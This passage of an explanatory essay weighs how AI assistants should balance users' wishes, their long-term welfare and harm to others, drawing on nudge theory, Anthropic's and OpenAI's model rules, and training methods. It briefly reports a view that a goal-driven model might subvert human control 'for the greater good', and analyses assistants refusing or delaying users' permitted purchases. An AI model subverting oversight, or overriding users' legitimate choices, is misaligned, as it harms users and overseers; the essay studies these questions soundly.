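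Mistakes are a serious problem even when everyone agrees about what is good. Suppose people later regret 100 out of every 1,000 purchases they make on credit. An assistant flags 80 of these, but it also flags 180 of the 900 purchases that people are happy with, so more than two-thirds of the flagged purchases are ones people would not regret. Suppose also that a regretted purchase lowers the buyer's welfare by 10 units and any other purchase raises it by 4. If the assistant refuses every flagged purchase, it prevents a loss of 800 units but also prevents a gain of 720, so people are better off by only 80 units.

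The assistant can do better by delaying every flagged purchase by a day than by refusing them, even if each delay loses the buyer half a unit. If half of the 80 buyers who would regret their purchase change their minds, people gain 400 units and lose 130, for a net gain of 270. If the assistant wrongly flagged 210 good purchases instead of 180, refusing would do more harm than good, but the delay would still produce a net gain. Mild interventions have an advantage when only the user is at risk, because people who know their own situation can correct the assistant's mistakes.

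### Who should choose the default?

Thaler and Sunstein's best-known example is a cafeteria where customers take more of whatever food comes first. The food has to go in some order, so no arrangement is neutral. Thaler and Sunstein suggest that the manager choose the order that leaves customers better off "as judged by themselves," with customers still free to take any food they want, including cake.

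Robert Sugden objects that customers may have no settled judgment for the manager to follow, which is the problem with corrected preferences. He also objects that Thaler and Sunstein have the manager look after customers' welfare from the outside. He would rather ask what arrangements the customers themselves have reason to accept. He thinks people can want the opportunity to get whatever they turn out to want, even if that changes from day to day. Tom might regard both the saving and the console as his own choices, and prefer an assistant that helps him with each.

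Thaler and Sunstein are right that an agent has to do something when Nina doesn't specify the number of tables. But unlike the cafeteria manager, the agent can ask her. Their argument is therefore weaker when a choice is large and infrequent, and a question is worth the interruption, but it remains strong for the hundreds of small settings that nobody wants to be asked about. Sugden's view gives developers a good reason to make every default visible and easy to change. It offers less guidance about Nina, because her opportunity to choose among four restaurants reduces other people's opportunity to eat at them.

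Anderson and colleagues propose making advice about long-term well-being optional. A user would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that does the task, a collaborator that thinks it through with her, or a coach that challenges her. The coach would base its objections on her stated goals and on evidence, and she could overrule it or leave the mode. They admit that defaults, labels and interface design could still steer people. Some of the people who would benefit most may never turn the coach on, since over half of the participants in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues chose the agreeable assistant. An optional mode would not help other diners either, because Nina has no reason to turn on a mode that leaves her with fewer tables.

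### Loyalty and power

Users may stop trusting an assistant that sometimes puts their long-term welfare, or other people's, ahead of what they want. If the assistant brings up Tom's savings whenever he wants to enjoy himself, he may stop telling it about his plans, and then it can't help him save. Nina won't want an agent that gives up her table whenever a stranger would enjoy it more.

Human professionals deal with this by being loyal within known limits. A lawyer argues her client's case but won't lie to the court, and the client can learn this before hiring her. Similarly, when Claude negotiates for a user, Anthropic wants it to be honest and considerate toward the other side without representing the other side's interests. A booking agent could refuse to use false names and still try as hard as it can to get Nina a good table.

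Another argument for plain obedience is safety. A comment in the LessWrong discussion *Claude's new constitution* reports the view that a model trained to have long-term goals could more easily conclude that it should subvert human control for the greater good. A model that only follows its current instructions would have less reason to do so. This is a good argument against giving an agent the open-ended goal of maximizing everyone's welfare, but a much weaker one against a narrow rule, such as never holding more than two tables. Anthropic's response, for now, is to rank human oversight of AI above Claude's broader ethical aims.

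Whoever writes the rules gains power over millions of decisions. A company that may override users for their own good can also use that freedom to benefit itself, for example by discouraging Tom from buying a console but not from upgrading his subscription. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives fairness as one reason to be open about such rules, because people should be able to understand and question how AI treats them. Outsiders can then object, though the company doesn't have to listen. Anderson and colleagues also propose that companies disclose what each mode optimizes for, so that auditors can compare its behavior with the company's claims.

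### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, the counterpart to Anthropic's constitution, OpenAI describes the assistant as a tool for empowering users and aims to maximize their autonomy as far as is safe and feasible. Anthropic puts more emphasis on users' long-term interests. In its January 2026 constitution, it asks Claude to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, without being paternalistic.

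OpenAI ranks the instructions its models receive by authority. Rules that nobody can override come first, followed by OpenAI's other rules, the instructions of companies that build on its models, and the instructions of users. Guidelines come last, and users can override them implicitly. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate permits swearing. OpenAI prefers to put as many of its own instructions as possible at this lowest level to avoid being paternalistic. Much of what it asks the assistant to do for users' benefit is therefore a default in Thaler and Sunstein's sense.

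OpenAI and Anthropic would probably both want the assistant to buy Tom's console. OpenAI tells its models to follow users' instructions unless they conflict with a higher rule. Anthropic wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions within their own lives. If Claude disagrees with how a user wants a program fixed, it may voice its concerns but should still try to do it the user's way. When a legal activity endangers only the user, Anthropic says Claude should generally err on the side of the user's autonomy. The companies differ mainly in how directly they ask the assistant to think about Tom's course before it places the order.

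Anthropic considers reliance on Claude acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. A user who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the situation changes if she has said that she wants to improve her skills. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. When OpenAI updated its rules in October 2025, it said that its models should support and respect users' real-world relationships. In December, OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) added principles for users aged 13 to 17. Paternalism is easier to defend for teenagers, since most people accept that they need more protection than adults.

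Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return because it adds value to their lives and not out of compulsion. The number of return visits is poor evidence of why people return, so Anthropic would need other evidence to know whether it had succeeded. OpenAI says it won't allow its models to be used for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy, though people can disagree about when a persuasive product becomes manipulative.

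Both companies are clearest about harm to other people when it is severe. The rules in OpenAI's text that nobody can override mostly forbid behavior that could contribute to catastrophes, cause direct physical harm or break the law. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if a user asks. Nina's request is legal, and the harm is slight. Anthropic does suggest imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the best policy for all of them, which is close to the argument from decision rules. It also counts refusing a reasonable request because of unlikely harms as a failure. Neither company says how much weight to give a small harm to many strangers.

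OpenAI gives broad latitude to companies that build on its models, partly because it trusts that those that restrict their users too much will be less competitive. Competition may protect Tom from an assistant that nags him, but not other diners from Nina's agent, because they aren't its customers.

### Do the models comply?

Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as intended. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes difficult test prompts for measuring how well models follow each principle, and OpenAI reported early progress but room for improvement. In October 2025, the company tested models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in which users showed signs of emotional reliance. It scored an updated GPT-5 as compliant in 97% of them, compared with 50% for the previous version. This suggests that training can change such behavior quickly. But OpenAI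 graded its own models with an automated test, and a model's compliance doesn't show that users became less dependent.

Models may also differ because the written rules leave hard choices open. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Jifan Zhang and colleagues gave 12 models from four companies requests that forced them to choose between two legitimate values. The models' behavior diverged significantly on more than 70,000 of these requests. OpenAI's models broke the company's own rules more often on requests where they disagreed strongly with one another. The tested models are no longer current, so the study is more useful as an example of how a developer can check compliance than as evidence of how well today's models comply.

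### Training on later consequences

An assistant can avoid some conflicts by asking for preferences in advance. For example, it could ask Tom on a quiet Sunday how to handle purchases on credit, and he might tell it to wait a day if the price is over 200 euros. It saves this rule with a date to ask him again. When he asks for the console, it reminds him of the rule and lets him override it. If he does, it later asks whether he is glad he did, and his answer helps show whether the rule or the exception was the mistake.

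In 2004, Thaler and the economist Shlomo Benartzi published results from a similar plan called Save More Tomorrow, in which employees agreed in advance to save part of their future pay raises. At the first company to use it, 78% of the employees offered the plan joined, and their average saving rate rose from 3.5% to 13.6% of pay over 40 months. They could leave at any time. Because they had chosen to join, some might have saved more even without the plan.

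Developers can also collect ratings after users know the consequences, which is often called hindsight feedback:

1. The assistant gives its advice, and the company keeps a record with the user's consent.
2. The user acts on the advice or ignores it.
3. After a delay that suits the decision, the company asks her how things turned out and whether the advice helped.
4. The company trains the reward model on these later ratings, alone or together with the immediate ones.

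Suppose the man who skipped his sister's wedding rates reassurance 8 on the day and 4 three months later. He would have rated candid advice 6 on the day and 7 three months later. Training favors reassurance if it uses the early ratings and candor if it uses the later ones.

The later ratings can be biased if some people don't reply. Suppose advice helps 500 users and harms 500. If 30% of the first group answer the survey but only 10% of the second, the company receives 150 favorable replies and 50 unfavorable ones, and the advice appears to have helped 75% of users. Someone may also rate advice highly because it changed what she wants. Anderson and colleagues add that follow-ups raise privacy concerns, and they would make the follow-ups optional and collect as little data as possible.

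In *RLHS*, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues (2025) show raters a simulated outcome of the advice before asking for a rating, so that they don't have to wait for the real one. In their experiments, which included shopping advice and restaurant recommendations, models trained this way served users' goals better than models trained with ordinary RLHF. A simulator can predict fairly well that a television will lack a feature the buyer wanted, but it is much less likely to predict how three years of reassurance will affect someone's friendships.

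A third approach is to train on early signs of a good outcome. Anderson and colleagues describe several versions. The least demanding checks single answers for behavior that psychologists link to well-being, such as encouraging a user to consider another person's perspective. A more demanding version trains a model to predict from an unfinished conversation how things will turn out. The most demanding compares whole conversations by their eventual results. They give the example of someone who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a fine answer once, but after several weeks of such answers the user may wish she had seen the truth sooner.

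The predictive model can reward progress during a conversation without creating a new goal. The reward for each step is the change in the predicted outcome, with the actual outcome replacing the prediction at the last step. Suppose the prediction starts at 0.4 and rises to 0.7, but the outcome turns out to be 0.5. The rewards are +0.3 and −0.2, which add up to 0.1, the outcome minus the starting prediction. The assistant can't change the starting prediction, so it can raise the total only by achieving a better outcome, not by making the conversation look promising for a while.

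This calculation still assumes that researchers can measure the actual outcome. Denton and colleagues point out that diary studies and other long-term methods are hard to scale, and the credit-assignment problem remains. If developers replace the outcome with something easier to measure, such as retention, they are again training on an imperfect proxy.

### How much should other people count?

None of these methods helps the other diners unless users happen to care about them. To take them into account directly, a developer can have the agent maximize

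score = benefit to the user − *w* × cost to others

where *w* is the weight on other people's losses. At *w* = 0 the agent has direct alignment, and at *w* = 1 it counts everyone equally. Suppose each of Nina's spare tables costs other people 2 units, while each additional table is worth less to her than the one before.

| Tables booked | Benefit to Nina | Cost to others | Score at *w* = 0 | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 1 | *w* = 2 |
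|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | **10** |
| 2 | 13 | 2 | 13 | 12 | **11** | 9 |
| 3 | 14.5 | 4 | 14.5 | **12.5** | 10.5 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 15 | 6 | **15** | 12 | 9 | 3 |

The agent books four tables if it ignores other people, and fewer as the weight *w* it gives them rises. It drops the fourth table once *w* exceeds 0.25, the third at 0.75 and the second at 1.5. If it counts everyone equally (*w* = 1), it still books two tables, because the second benefits Nina more than it harms others.

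A mistake about the size of the harm has the same effect as a wrong weight. If the developer thinks a spare table harms others by only 1 unit, an agent with *w* = 1 books three tables, and the true total welfare is 10.5 instead of 11. If the developer thinks the harm is 4 units, the agent books one table and the total is 10. Over 10 million such requests, underestimating the harm would lose 5 million units of welfare, and overestimating it would lose 10 million.

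Some harms shouldn't be part of such a sum. Suppose the agent could get Nina into the best restaurant in town by posing as a stranger and canceling his reservation. If she gains 20 units and he loses 8, this option scores 12 at *w* = 1, more than any option in the table. Zhou and colleagues argue that a single score is valid only if the objectives are measurable, comparable, stable across contexts and legitimate to trade against one another. Spare bookings may roughly meet these conditions, but impersonation doesn't meet the last one. A developer should therefore rule it out before the agent compares scores.

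Zhou and colleagues also want the system's possible actions to include asking a question, admitting uncertainty, refusing, and referring a decision to a human. If Nina wants a second table because her father uses a wheelchair and she doesn't know which restaurant has a ramp, asking one question may help more than a better estimate of *w*.

### Prices, caps and design rules

Public rules can protect other people without making the agent less loyal to its user. Suppose restaurants charge a fee worth 2 units for every canceled table. Nina's net benefit from booking one, two, three or four tables is then 10, 11, 10.5 or 9, so a perfectly loyal agent books two, just as an agent with *w* = 1 would. Korinek and Balwit favor taxes over bans when some of an activity is worthwhile but people would do too much of it without regulation, and they note that the revenue can go to the people harmed. However,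 a fee has to match the harm, which raises the same measurement problem, and rich users may hardly notice it.

A cap of two tables per person would have the same effect on Nina. It would also stop someone who needs three, even if her need were much greater than the harm to others. Caps work better where harm rises sharply at a known limit. In the German electricity simulation, an hourly fee barely lowered the peak. A fixed limit on the total load would protect the transformer directly, but someone would still have to divide the available power among the households.

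A price can protect future people if it includes the damage they will suffer. If the electricity price included the cost of emissions, a home assistant that only minimized the bill would take that damage into account. The right price depends on the social discount rate, which is disputed. A developer who chose the weight *w* for future people would face the same dispute, but a government at least has to answer to voters for its choice.

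Design rules can protect Tom from his own choices more precisely than prices can. A fee on credit purchases might deter him, but it would also charge someone who needed credit to replace a broken refrigerator. European Union law generally gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from an online purchase or a credit agreement, so Tom could return the console after thinking it over. A rule that requires apps to offer daily limits would help people who want to use an app less, without restricting anyone else.

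| Remedy | User's own later welfare | Other people now | Future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences stated in advance | Helps if the user foresees the conflict | Helps only if the user cares | Helps only if the user cares |
| Ratings after the consequences | Helps with effects the user notices | Little help | No help |
| Predicted long-term outcomes | Helps if the prediction is sound | Helps only if researchers measure effects on others | Very hard to check |
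| A weighted cost to others | No help | Helps if developers estimate the harm well | Helps, but the weight is disputed |
| Prices | Clumsy | Help if they match the harm | Help if they include future damage |
| Caps | Help if users set their own | Help most where harm has a threshold | Help if they limit total damage |
| Design rules | Help if users can undo or limit choices | Help with specific harmful features | Help if they limit emissions or waste |

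Korinek and Balwit also think it is increasingly important for society to impose rules on AI systems themselves as well as on the people who operate them, because some operators will ignore other people's interests and well-meaning ones may fail to control their systems. They suggest assessing an AI system's likely effects on society, using assessments modeled on those that governments require before a highway or an airport is built. Rules for AI systems can also be easier to enforce than rules for people. Korinek and Balwit point out that bias in lending decisions is easier to detect in an algorithm than it was in individual loan officers. A regulator could similarly send a booking agent a thousand requests like Nina's and count how many tables it holds.
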